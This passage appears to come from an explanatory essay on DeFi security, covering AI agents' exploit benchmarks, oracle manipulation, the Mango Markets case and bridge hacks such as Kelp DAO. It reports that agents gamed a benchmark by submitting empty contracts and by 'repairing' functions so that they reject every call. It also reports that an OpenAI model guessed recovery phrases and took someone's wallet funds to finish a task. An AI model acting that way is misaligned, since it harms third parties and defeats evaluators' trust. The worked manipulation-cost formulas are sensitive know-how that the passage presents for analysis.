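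Cao and colleagues list nine notable flash-loan attacks in 2020. The largest took $26.6 million from a service called Harvest. Two of the nine used reentrancy, because a flash loan can finance any exploit that needs money. By then, some services had limited how far one trade could move a price. Harvest's attacker kept each trade within the limit and repeated it, as an optimizer would under an added constraint.

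### Programs that search for exploits

Programmers had been automating the search for flaws in ordinary software for years. In the next step, usually called automated exploit generation, a program must also show that someone can use the flaw. *Beyond Detection* (2026) explains that for a smart contract, this means producing a series of transactions that causes the damage.

The simplest method is fuzzing, which calls a contract with large numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for forbidden results. Symbolic execution is more systematic. It treats the inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions for following a given path through the code, and uses a solver to find values that satisfy them all. If the path ends in an unauthorized payment, those values are an input that triggers it. Other tools use program synthesis, which assembles candidate attacks from building blocks such as "borrow",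 "swap" and "repay" and discards those that cannot reach the goal.

*PoCo* (2025), a paper on exploit generation with AI, cites two examples from this tradition: Ethploit, which builds on fuzzing, and Foray, which synthesizes attacks on flaws in the logic of DeFi services. These methods work best when their designers already know what kind of flaw to look for. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes the earlier tools as dependent on handmade templates or symbolic analysis of specific conditions. For example, a template for reentrancy will not find the second bZx attack, in which each contract behaved as its programmers expected and the profit came from the relation between two prices.

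Copying somebody else's exploit avoids the search altogether. A transaction normally waits in public view until a block producer includes it. A bot can run each waiting transaction on a private copy of the chain, with its own address in place of the sender's. If this makes a profit, the bot submits its version with a higher fee so that it runs before the original. The bot's owner does not need to know that a flaw exists. Attackers can hide their transactions from these bots by sending them privately to a block producer, but the block producer could copy them too. Qin and colleagues noted that miners, who chose the order of transactions in 2020, could have taken flash-loan profits for themselves. Defenders can also copy an attack and return the money.

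### AI agents on SCONE-bench

A language-model agent can read unfamiliar code, form a hypothesis about it, write a test and revise the hypothesis when the test fails, so it does not need a template for each kind of flaw. Smart contracts suit such an agent well because a proposed exploit is easy to check. The agent can run it on a copy of the chain and see whether the attacker's balance goes up.

In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent received the source code and a private copy of the blockchain as of a chosen block. It had an hour to write a program that would increase its balance by at least 0.1 units of the chain's currency. The agent started with a million coins, so it did not need a flash loan. Xiao and colleagues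 excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts for $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of the contracts had been attacked several years earlier, so the models could have read about those attacks in training. A better test is the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these, for $4.6 million. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that were attacked after its own training data ended.

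Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's complexity had no meaningful relation to its revenue, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. The dollar total is therefore a poor measure of skill when there are few cases, but it does capture differences that a count of successes would miss. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw in one contract, and GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 went on to drain every pool that listed the vulnerable token, whereas GPT-5 left money behind, much as the bZx attackers had.

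All these contracts had a flaw that somebody had already found, but a real attacker does not know which contracts are flawed. Xiao and colleagues therefore selected 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and ran GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 once on each. Each agent found two new exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 altogether.

One flaw was in a token contract with a public function for estimating rewards. Its developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, so each call also credited the caller with tokens. A volunteer rescued the money at risk. The other flaw was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator had not named a recipient for the trading fees, anyone could claim them. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

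GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 for each flaw. It found only two flaws, so slightly worse luck would have meant a loss. But nearly all the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker who could rule out some of those in advance would do better. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the computation needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds in the six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

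*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, exploited all 12 within eight attempts and took $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues calculate that revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. The rate is uncertain because a few large contracts dominate the totals, but no earlier model had exploited every contract in the set.

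### Other tests and a result of zero

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released OpenAI's own benchmark, which draws on 117 flaws, most of them reported by human auditors in public competitions. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives GPT-5.3-Codex a score of 71.0% for exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI suggests that exploiting a flaw is easier because the goal is explicit and the agent can keep trying until the money is gone. An agent that has to list every flaw sometimes stops after finding one.

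EVMbench runs its contracts on an empty local chain, without the tokens and neighboring contracts that a deployed contract would have. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the dataset and found at least four flaws labeled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) got a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 attacks that happened after every tested model's release, and gave each of five agents up to six hours per case on a copy of the chain from just before the attack. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. When the agents only had to find the flaw, the best one succeeded in 13 of 20 cases. Peng and colleagues report that the agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, knew too little about the other contracts involved, or gave up after several failed transactions. The agents also failed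 to put together the necessary sequences of approvals, flash loans and calls.

Much of the difference from SCONE-bench probably comes from the test conditions. SCONE-bench agents had eight attempts and began with a million coins, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The cases also differed, and with about 20 in each set, a few unusually hard ones can noticeably affect the results. Weaker models cannot explain the difference, because one of the five agents used Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench.

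The largest of these tests so far, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), contains 541 past attacks. On the 200 cases used to test exploitation, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, recovered an average of 43.7% of the real attacker's profit. It took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 per case. It averaged 50.5% on cases of medium difficulty, which typically need several steps and a flash loan, so by June 2026 agents could carry out some of these sequences. The test was easier in one respect, because the agent was told what type of flaw to look for and which function contained it. Without those hints, the same agent identified both correctly in only 37.5% of cases.

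Huang and colleagues recorded how the profit grew during each run. An agent typically worked for a long time without earning anything, made a small test transaction that succeeded, and then raised its profit to the maximum within a few more steps. The agent spends most of its effort on one part of the optimization problem, finding the sequence, and then solves the other part, choosing the amounts, quickly.

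Nearly every one of the 541 attacks fit into a single transaction. A slow attack like the one on The DAO would not appear in the set, so we can learn little from these results about attacks that take days.

The agents also exploited the benchmark. In an early version, Huang and colleagues gave 0.3 points for any exploit program that compiled, and agents earned them by submitting empty contracts. In the repair task, the first scoring rule rewarded agents for blocking the attack. Some did this by making the function reject every call, which also locked out honest users. Huang and colleagues stopped awarding points for compilation and rewarded repairs only if the contract still accepted past legitimate transactions. Even under the new repair rule, an agent running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1.1% of cases.

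### AI in real attacks

It is harder to tell whether criminals use these methods, because a transaction on the blockchain looks the same whoever wrote it. The best-known suspected case is the November 2025 attack on Balancer, an exchange that lost over $120 million through an error in how its code rounded numbers. The security firm Halborn reported signs that the attacker had used an AI assistant, according to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026). Even if the attacker did, using an assistant to write code is very different from having an agent carry out the whole attack.

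An attacker took $26 million from Truebit, one of the 12 contracts in the May 2026 test. The research firm Chainalysis found that the same address had taken 5 ETH from a much smaller service twelve days earlier. Chainalysis concluded, in a report quoted in BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, that the attacker had been searching methodically through many contracts. A patient person with conventional tools could also have done that.

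Small thefts may be better evidence. When examining a contract costs a dollar or two, an attacker can afford to check old contracts that hold too little to justify a skilled person's time. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) counts 33 attacks on outdated contracts on one chain, BNB Chain, in the first half of 2026, each causing losses of between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars. Beosin attributes them to attackers who scan old contracts in bulk with AI. Beosin sells security services, so it has an interest in the threat, but the pattern is what one would expect as search gets cheaper.

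Criminals also use AI in scams that don't involve smart contracts. An article reposted by the crypto exchange LCX describes people using it to impersonate support staff and fake video calls, which can persuade victims to hand over their money directly.

At least one AI model has taken cryptocurrency without being asked to. Schenck (2026) reports in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* that an OpenAI research model needed test tokens for an assignment in June 2026 and could not find any. It tried common recovery phrases, the lists of words from which wallets derive their private keys, until one opened somebody's wallet. Its reasoning included ethical objections before it went ahead. The model exploited a badly chosen key rather than a contract, and took the money only to finish the assignment.

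## Manipulating the prices that contracts read

In the second bZx attack, the lender valued collateral at a price that the borrower could change. Such a price is a manipulable input, a value that a contract treats as fact but an attacker can change. Other contracts use prices to calculate rewards or the value of fund shares. Zhou and colleagues found that price oracle attacks were the most common type among the 181 incidents they surveyed, at 15%, although few academic papers had addressed them.

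### What it costs to move a price

In a constant-product pool, the price grows with the square of the reserve that traders pay into. If that reserve is x, an attacker who wants to raise the price by a factor m must multiply x by √m, which means paying in

(√m − 1) · x.

For a pool with $1 million on the paying side, and ignoring fees, this gives:

| Price rises by a factor of | Attacker pays in |
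|---|---|
| 2 | $414,000 |
| 4 | $1 million |
| 9 | $2 million |
| 100 | $9 million |

The attacker recovers most of this by selling the tokens back to the pool before the transaction ends. If the pool charges 0.3% and keeps the fee in its reserves, quadrupling the price and then undoing the trade costs about $3,000. Borrowing the $1 million through a flash loan at Aave's 0.09% fee would add $900. With a deeper pool, the attacker has to borrow more but still loses only a small fraction of the loan.

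Whether the attack pays depends on what the attacker can do while the price is high. Let C be the ordinary market value of the attacker's collateral, r the share of the collateral's value that the lender will lend, and F the fees. Once the price has risen by a factor m, the attacker can borrow r · m · C and abandon the collateral, for a profit of

r · m · C − C − F.

Ignoring fees, the attacker profits whenever the price rises by a factor m greater than 1/r, where r is the share of the collateral's value that the lender will lend. If that share is 75%, the price only has to rise by a little more than a third. If the price quadruples, collateral that was worth $1 million supports a loan of $3 million, and the attacker keeps almost $2 million. The attacker can't borrow more than the lender has available. A lender can lower that limit by capping the total it lends against each token, but fees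 are so low that an attacker can still profit within the cap.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can get the collateral at its ordinary price, as the bZx attacker did from the token's issuer. An attacker who has to buy it from the pool pays √m times the starting price on average. The attack is then profitable only if r · √m is greater than 1, so when r is 75%, the price has to rise by about 78%. In the pool above, $1 million buys tokens that the lender will value at $2 million after the purchase. The attacker borrows $1.5 million against them, never sells them back, and is $500,000 ahead.

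### Averages, medians and limits

These figures apply to a contract that reads the spot price, which is the pool's price at that moment. Developers can make the price a contract reads harder to manipulate in several ways.

One defense is to average the price over time. The contract might use the average of the last 30 minutes, which is 150 blocks of 12 seconds on Ethereum. To double that average with a one-block spike, an attacker has to raise the price by a factor of 151. By the formula, that takes $11.3 million in a pool with $1 million on the paying side. The attacker can't use a flash loan, because the price has to stay high after the transaction ends. Once it ends, anyone who can get the token elsewhere can sell it to the pool at the inflated price. If these sales bring the price all the way back down, the attacker is left with tokens worth about $0.9 million and has lost $10.4 million.

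Moving the price by less and holding it there for longer requires less money up front but does not cost less overall. Doubling the price for all 150 blocks requires only $414,000 at the start, but other traders can take about $121,000 from the attacker in every block, or $18 million in total.

The average protects a lender only if those other traders exist. For an obscure token, the attacker may own most of the supply, leaving others little to sell. A validator who produces two blocks in a row can also buy the token at the end of the first block to raise its price, then sell it at the start of the second before anyone else can act.

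Averages also react slowly to real price changes. If a token suddenly falls from $1 to 50 cents, its 30-minute average is still 75 cents 15 minutes later. A contract that lends 75% of the average would then lend about 56 cents against collateral worth 50 cents. Borrowers can take advantage of this without manipulating the price.

Another approach is to use prices from outside the blockchain. Several independent services each report a price, and the contract takes the median. With nine services, an attacker who controls four cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest reports, so the attacker has to corrupt a fifth service or move the markets where the services get their prices. Moving those markets takes real capital, since flash loans cannot be used on outside exchanges, and the attacker has to hold the price long enough for the services to read it. But if the token is thinly traded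 everywhere, the attacker may be able to afford this, and the honest services will all report the distorted price.

A contract can also limit how far a price may move, for example by rejecting any update that differs from the last one by more than 10%. Quadrupling the price then takes 15 updates. If the contract accepts one an hour, the attacker has to hold the price up for most of a day. If the limit applies to each trade instead, the attacker can repeat the trade, as Harvest's attacker did in 2020. In a real crash, the limit leaves the contract with a price above the market price. Some contracts stop lending when that happens, which prevents new bad loans but may also prevent anyone from closing the old ones.

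### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from it by moving real markets with his own money, in less than an hour:

1. He opened two accounts and put about $5 million into each.
2. One account sold the other perpetual futures on more than 480 million MNGO, Mango's own token, at just under 4 cents each. A perpetual future is a bet on a price with no end date, in which the buyer gains whatever the seller loses.
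3. He bought MNGO on the other exchanges from which Mango's oracle took its prices. The price rose more than tenfold.
4. Mango counted the buying account's gain as collateral. He borrowed other depositors' tokens against it and withdrew them.

The second step cost him almost nothing, because he was on both sides of the bet. But every one-cent rise in MNGO then added about $4.8 million to the buying account's usable collateral. The selling account lost the same amount with each rise, and its total losses far exceeded the $5 million it held. Mango had no way to collect the rest. MNGO's price fell once he stopped buying, leaving the loans with almost no collateral.

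Mango's oracle correctly reported what people were paying for MNGO. Taking the median of several exchanges would not have helped, because the trader was buying on the exchanges the oracle used. The flaw was in Mango's lending rule, which let someone borrow $110 million against a gain in a token whose price a few million dollars could move.

Eisenberg returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's token holders, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He did not deny what he had done, and called it a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Jonathan Schmalfeld, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction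 Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024), objected to the verdict because Eisenberg had not lied to anyone and "didn’t even lie to the machine."

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for reasons close to Schmalfeld's. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that it required users to promise repayment. Mango had only a function labeled "borrow", which its developers could as easily have called "access collateral". Eisenberg also hadn't misstated the value of his collateral, because the platform measured that itself.

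The last point is true, but MNGO traded at the price Mango read because Eisenberg was buying it. The acquittal is a narrow win for "code is law" because it depended on the absence of a promise, which a lender could add with a sentence in its terms of service. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) finds another limit in the ruling. What a platform's code allows can affect what its users may expect of each other, but the judge instead assessed the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market.

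The prosecutors' appeal is the latest reported step in the case. In a brief dated 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment. They also cited Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level until they repaid. They compared Mango's code to the software that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause it, as they did after the attack. The user guide seems the stronger point because it addresses the judge's finding that nobody had asked for repayment. The reversal did not free Eisenberg, who was serving four years in an unrelated case.

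Other defendants have already used the ruling. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing at which a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno compared his client to Eisenberg, months before a different judge acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers. In the Uranium Finance case, a jury took about two hours to convict the defendant of fraud and money laundering, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports. His lawyer had also disputed who carried out the exploit, so we can't infer much from the verdict about how juries see the argument from code.

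### When the price is a symptom

Researchers usually classify attacks like these as price manipulation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, argue that this label often describes the visible result rather than the cause. They propose a broader category, economic-state manipulation. An economic state is any value or relation in a service whose integrity affects the outcome of an operation, such as a price, the exchange rate of a share or the reserves of a pool.

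Their definition assumes that every sensitive operation, such as lending, has a condition Φ that its inputs, limits and results should satisfy. A service is vulnerable if an attacker can bring about a sequence of steps in which

the operation takes effect, Φ is false, and Δ > ε.

Δ is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome of the same operation with Φ intact, and ε is a threshold that excludes trivial differences. The contract's code generally does not specify Φ in full. If it did, the contract could check Φ itself. Somebody therefore has to work out what the designers intended, and people can disagree about that. Two researchers sorted the cases independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

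Wu and colleagues collected 276 real attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of $524 million. They divided them into four categories by cause:

| Category | What goes wrong | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Price source | The contract uses a price that an attacker can move, that its oracle miscalculates, or that is out of date | 93 |
| Internal accounting | The contract miscalculates what a share or position is worth, or credits the wrong person | 54 |
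| Pool state | Tokens or ownership shares enter or leave an exchange pool outside its normal rules | 101 |
| Execution time | The contract acts without an effective limit on the result, or reads a value before updating it | 28 |

An attack on EGD Finance belongs in the first category. EGD paid rewards in its own token and used a pool's spot price to calculate how many tokens to give each user. The attacker used a flash loan to push that price down, so the same reward converted to many more tokens.

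The February 2026 attack on the XDK token looked similar from outside but had a different cause. XDK traded against another token, GPC, in a constant-product pool. XDK's developers had added a feature meant to recycle abandoned deposits. Whenever someone sold XDK to the pool, the feature took XDK out but left the GPC and the abandoned ownership shares in place. A proper withdrawal would have canceled those shares and taken out both tokens in proportion.

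The attacker combined this with two standard pool functions, sync and skim. Sync sets the pool's recorded reserves to match the tokens it actually holds, and skim pays out any tokens above the recorded amount. The attacker sent XDK to the pool as if to sell it, which triggered the removal. A sync recorded the lower reserve just before the attacker's tokens arrived. The pool then held more XDK than its records showed, so the attacker called skim and got the tokens back. Each round reduced the pool's XDK without reducing the attacker's.

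Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each token and the attacker has 100 XDK. Selling them normally would bring in about 91 GPC. If each round removes 100 XDK from the pool, after nine rounds it holds 100 XDK and still 1,000 GPC. The price of XDK has risen from 1 GPC to 10, and the attacker's 100 XDK now sell for 500 GPC. Raising the price that far by trading would have required paying in 2,162 GPC. That cost formula holds only if the product of the pool's two balances stays constant, and here the token's own code was reducing it.

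The pool applied its formula correctly to its reserves, and no oracle had failed. A time-averaged price would not have protected the pool's depositors, because the attacker took the money from the pool itself and did not need a lender to use a distorted price.

Internal accounting can fail in the same way even when every outside price is correct. The lender Onyx issued shares to its depositors and valued each share by dividing the tokens it held by the number of shares. An attacker transferred tokens to Onyx without asking for shares in return. Because very few shares existed, the transfer greatly increased the value of each one as collateral, and the attacker borrowed against them. A rounding error in withdrawals then let the attacker recover the donated tokens, which would otherwise have fully secured the loan.

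By these counts, a better price source would have addressed the root cause in only about a third of the attacks. That share depends on which attacks are counted. Wu and colleagues excluded attacks that clearly came from other known flaws, such as missing access controls, but they included LUME, a token with a function that let anyone destroy the pool's tokens. Many programmers would call that a missing access control. A stricter selection would leave fewer attacks in the pool category, so price sources would account for a larger share.

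Even under their classification, the most common single cause is a contract's direct use of a spot price, which accounts for 27.2% of the attacks and led to bZx's losses in 2020. Tokens whose code changes a pool's balances, like XDK, account for another 26.1%.

The second group hardly appears among 91 related flaws that reviewers reported in public audit competitions. Wu and colleagues suggest that security-conscious projects have learned to avoid it. Another possible explanation is that people who issue such tokens rarely pay for an audit. Flaws in internal accounting make up 34.1% of the audit findings but about 20% of the attacks. Attackers may be slower to find these flaws because they have to understand how a particular service does its accounting.

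Automated tools miss many of these flaws. Wu and colleagues compared seven detectors, and the best, SmartCat, identified 139 of the 276 attacks, or 50.4%. SmartCat analyzes the attacker's contract, so it works only after the attacker has deployed one. GPTScan, which analyzes the victim's source code using a language model, found 134 but raised false alarms on 54 of 441 reputable applications. DeFiScope has a higher published detection rate, 80%, but that was measured on its own set of 95 attacks.

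GPTScan relied on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, but a newer model would not have fixed all its failures. The tool passes the model only functions that it has selected by name and keyword. In an attack on a token called WSM, the faulty function took its price straight from an exchange. Its name, fetchPrice, did not match the filter, so GPTScan never passed it to the model. Most other detectors also look for patterns that their designers chose in advance, which tend to involve trades and prices. SmartCat caught 74% of the XDK-like cases it could analyze, but only 5 of 13 in which a service miscalculated the value of its shares.

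### A forged price at Hydration

An attacker can forge the message that delivers a price instead of manipulating markets or accounting. Hydration, a DeFi blockchain in the Polkadot network, accepted price updates through Wormhole, a system that carries messages between blockchains. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that an attacker forged one of these updates in early December 2026. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed about 1,421 ETH against it. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest.

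The attacker did not have to buy any tokens to move the price, so a deep market for the collateral would not have helped. Averaging might not have helped much either, because a large enough false price distorts an average even if it lasts only a moment. A limit on the size of each update probably would have worked, since a legitimate update almost never multiplies a price by thousands, but it would only have slowed an attacker who could keep forging updates. To stop the forgeries, Hydration needed to verify that messages from outside its blockchain were genuine.

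## Forged messages between blockchains

A bridge releases or creates tokens on one blockchain when it receives evidence of an event on another. It has to act on messages from outside its own chain, as Hydration's lending market did with prices, and a forged message can empty it.

A contract on Ethereum cannot directly read the state of another chain, such as Solana, or any other data from outside Ethereum. It receives information about Solana only when somebody sends a transaction reporting what happened there.

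### How a bridge works

Suppose a user wants to move 10 tokens from Ethereum to Arbitrum, a cheaper chain built on top of it, and later bring them back:

1. The user sends 10 tokens to an escrow contract on Ethereum, which locks them.
2. The bridge's attesters, who report on one chain to the other, wait until the network is unlikely to undo the deposit and then send a report to Arbitrum.
3. A contract on Arbitrum checks the report and mints (creates) 10 tokens for the user.
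4. To return, the user burns (destroys) the 10 tokens on Arbitrum. The attesters report this to Ethereum, and the escrow contract releases the original 10.

The bridge has an invariant:

tokens locked on Ethereum ≥ tokens minted on all other chains.

Neither contract can check the invariant, because each can read only its own blockchain. The invariant holds only if the reports are true, so it matters who makes them.

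Many bridges use a committee. The contract stores a list of public keys and accepts a report once enough of their owners, say five out of nine, have signed it.

A light client relies on the other chain's own validators instead. It is a contract that stores the other chain's block headers, short summaries that the validators sign. Each header includes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from the top of a tree of hashes that covers everything in the block. To prove that a deposit is in the block, someone supplies the hashes along its branch, and the contract recalculates the one at the top. A block with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Checking the validators' signatures uses a lot of gas, so some bridges check them off the chain and submit a validity proof, a short mathematical proof that they did so correctly.

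A third design uses a challenge period. The contract accepts a report provisionally, and anyone watching both chains can object before the contract pays out. One honest watcher is enough to catch a false report, but users have to wait. Withdrawals to Ethereum through Arbitrum's own bridge take about a week.

### Wormhole, Nomad and Ronin

Three bridges lost more than $1 billion between them in 2022, according to the security firm Hypernative (2026). Two of the bridges had faulty code. Only Ronin's loss came from compromised signers and validators, though Hypernative attributes all three losses to them.

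Wormhole had a committee of 19 signers. In February 2022 an attacker minted 120,000 wrapped ether on Solana, worth about $320 million, without depositing anything on Ethereum. Wormhole's contract relied on a separate system program to check signatures but failed to confirm that the result came from that program, so the attacker was able to supply a fake one.

Nomad used a challenge period. A routine upgrade in 2022 marked the value zero as an approved proof whose challenge period had already ended. Looking up a message that nobody had proved also returned zero, so the contract accepted every such message. In August people took about $190 million. Hundreds of them copied an earlier theft and put in their own address.

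The Ronin bridge's code worked, but attackers stole the keys used to approve withdrawals. Each withdrawal required signatures from five of nine validators. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them, and the operator of a fifth had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf and never withdrew the permission, so a single break-in gave the attackers all five signatures. In March 2022 they signed two withdrawals worth about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

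### Kelp DAO

Kelp DAO takes deposits of ether, stakes them to earn rewards, and issues a token called rsETH as a receipt. Its bridge locked rsETH on Ethereum and minted copies on other chains, using a messaging system called LayerZero. Services called verifiers watch one chain and sign reports for another. Each application on LayerZero chooses its verifiers and how many must agree. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

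On 18 April 2026 this verifier signed a message reporting that 116,500 rsETH had been transferred from a chain called Unichain. Nobody had made the transfer. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), Unichain had sent only 307 messages on this route, but Ethereum accepted a message numbered 308. The escrow contract released the 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, which left it with 223 rsETH. The verifier also signed a second forged message, for another 40,000 rsETH, but by then Kelp had frozen the recipient's address.

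The attackers never had the verifier's keys. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), they tricked a LayerZero developer in March and used the access they gained to tamper with two servers that supplied the verifier with data about Unichain. They then knocked an outside data provider offline, which left the verifier dependent on those two servers. The servers still returned correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

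LayerZero's report assesses each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verifiers | Kelp | Failed, because no second verifier could disagree |
| Sources of data about Unichain | LayerZero Labs | Failed, because attackers controlled the only ones left |
| Waiting for a transaction to become final | LayerZero Labs | Had no effect, because the attackers invented a transaction that looked final |
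| Custody of the signing keys | LayerZero Labs | Held |
| Signature check on Ethereum | The contract | Held, because the signature was genuine |

### Who chose a single verifier

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp for relying on one verifier against LayerZero's advice. Kelp replied that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation. Kelp also said that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never used it to recommend a change, the news site Unchained reported. In May, Kelp claimed that LayerZero staff had reviewed the setup in eight meetings over about two and a half years, according to another Unchained article.

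On 8 May LayerZero (2026) admitted that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. In its full report ten days later, it added that Kelp had reduced the number of verifiers the bridge required from two to one.

Most of these claims can be true together. Kelp decided that one signature was enough, and LayerZero Labs signed a false report. OpenZeppelin found that single-verifier setups were common and appeared in LayerZero's reference materials, even though LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers. A customer is still responsible for a setting that its supplier offers as the default and approves.

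A second verifier would have helped only if it had its own sources of data. If attackers have a 1% chance of corrupting each of two independent verifiers, they have a 0.01% chance of corrupting both. If the two read from the same servers, the chance of corrupting both rises toward 1%. Similarly, Ronin's nine validators offered less protection than nine independent ones would have.

LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign messages for any application that uses it as its only attester. Kelp raised its requirement to four independent attesters, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations*.

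### The damage at Aave

Selling 116,500 rsETH at once would have pushed its price down, so the attackers instead deposited 89,567 rsETH with Aave as collateral and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all in ether. The price of rsETH normally follows ether's closely, so Aave allowed loans of up to 95% of the value of the rsETH deposited. The attackers' loans had health factors between 1.01 and 1.03, which made them sound under Aave's rules. Aave began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft.

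Two days later, the escrow held 40,373 rsETH to back 152,577 on other chains. (Both figures probably include stolen rsETH that the attackers had sent through the bridge to Arbitrum.) That left 112,204 tokens with nothing behind them, and Aave's losses depended on how Kelp divided the shortfall:

| Who bears the shortfall | Loss on each token | Aave's bad debt |
|---|---|---|
| All holders of rsETH | 112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204) = 15.1% | $123.7 million |
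| Only holders on other chains | 1 − 40,373 / 152,577 = 73.5% | $230.1 million |

The shortfall is the same in both cases, but spreading it out leaves less bad debt because borrowers absorb the first part of any loss. Someone who has borrowed $95 against $100 of rsETH bears the first $5 of a fall in its value, and Aave's depositors bear the rest. When the loss is spread across more borrowers, more of them absorb that first $5.

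Aave's depositors began withdrawing their funds before Kelp decided, a run that Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) describes. On five chains, Aave had lent out almost all its ether, so the remaining depositors could not withdraw theirs. Many of them had never owned any rsETH, but had lent their ether to Aave, which accepted rsETH as collateral.

A coalition of crypto projects raised over $300 million to restore the backing, including about 10,000 ETH from LayerZero, half of it as a loan, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. A council with emergency powers over Arbitrum froze 30,766 ETH linked to the theft. People who said they were victims of earlier North Korean hacks then sued to claim the frozen ETH. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's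 remaining rsETH positions* describes a recovery plan that temporarily changed Aave's price oracle for rsETH so that the attackers' collateral could be seized.

### Bridge failures in late 2026

Kelp's contracts had no known bug, but faulty code was behind several later bridge failures. The largest was at Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin. CryptoDesk's *Four Bitcoin Bridges Broke in Three Weeks* (2026) reports that in September somebody created unbacked tokens by exploiting an error in how Liquid's software stored the results of earlier checks. They exchanged these tokens for about 4,019 real bitcoins, worth $320 million, more than Kelp lost. They described themselves as well-meaning hackers and returned about 3,400 bitcoins the next day, but did not return 598, worth $47 million.

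CryptoDesk also covers three smaller cases from that month. Three more followed in late November. White covers two of them in *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million* and the third in *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million*.

| Service | Date in 2026 | Amount | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | June, discovered in September | $3 million | Code counted one deposit twice |
| Symbiosis | 11 September | $336,000 | Faulty contract let an attacker mint 46.1 billion unbacked tokens |
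| Chainflip | 12 September | $736,000 | Code refunded deposits it had already paid out |
| Chainflip | 21 November | $12 million | Apparent theft of the signing key |
| Cyber | 21 November | $990,000 | Not disclosed; the attacker minted tokens on Solana and unlocked real ones on Ethereum |
| Fusionist | 22 November | $1.87 million | Not disclosed; the attacker minted about 10 quadrillion tokens |

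The Symbiosis attacker minted several thousand times as many bitcoin tokens as there are bitcoins, but could sell only about four. Nomic's shortfall went unnoticed for 74 days because nobody compared the tokens in circulation with the bitcoin behind them. A person or program that reads both chains can check a bridge's invariant, even though the contracts can't.

Chainflip's second loss is harder to explain. The service divides its signing key among 150 validators, 100 of whom must cooperate to sign, and replaces the key every three days. Chainflip said it had found out how the key leaked, but it had not published the explanation.

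### Proving the code and checking the other chain

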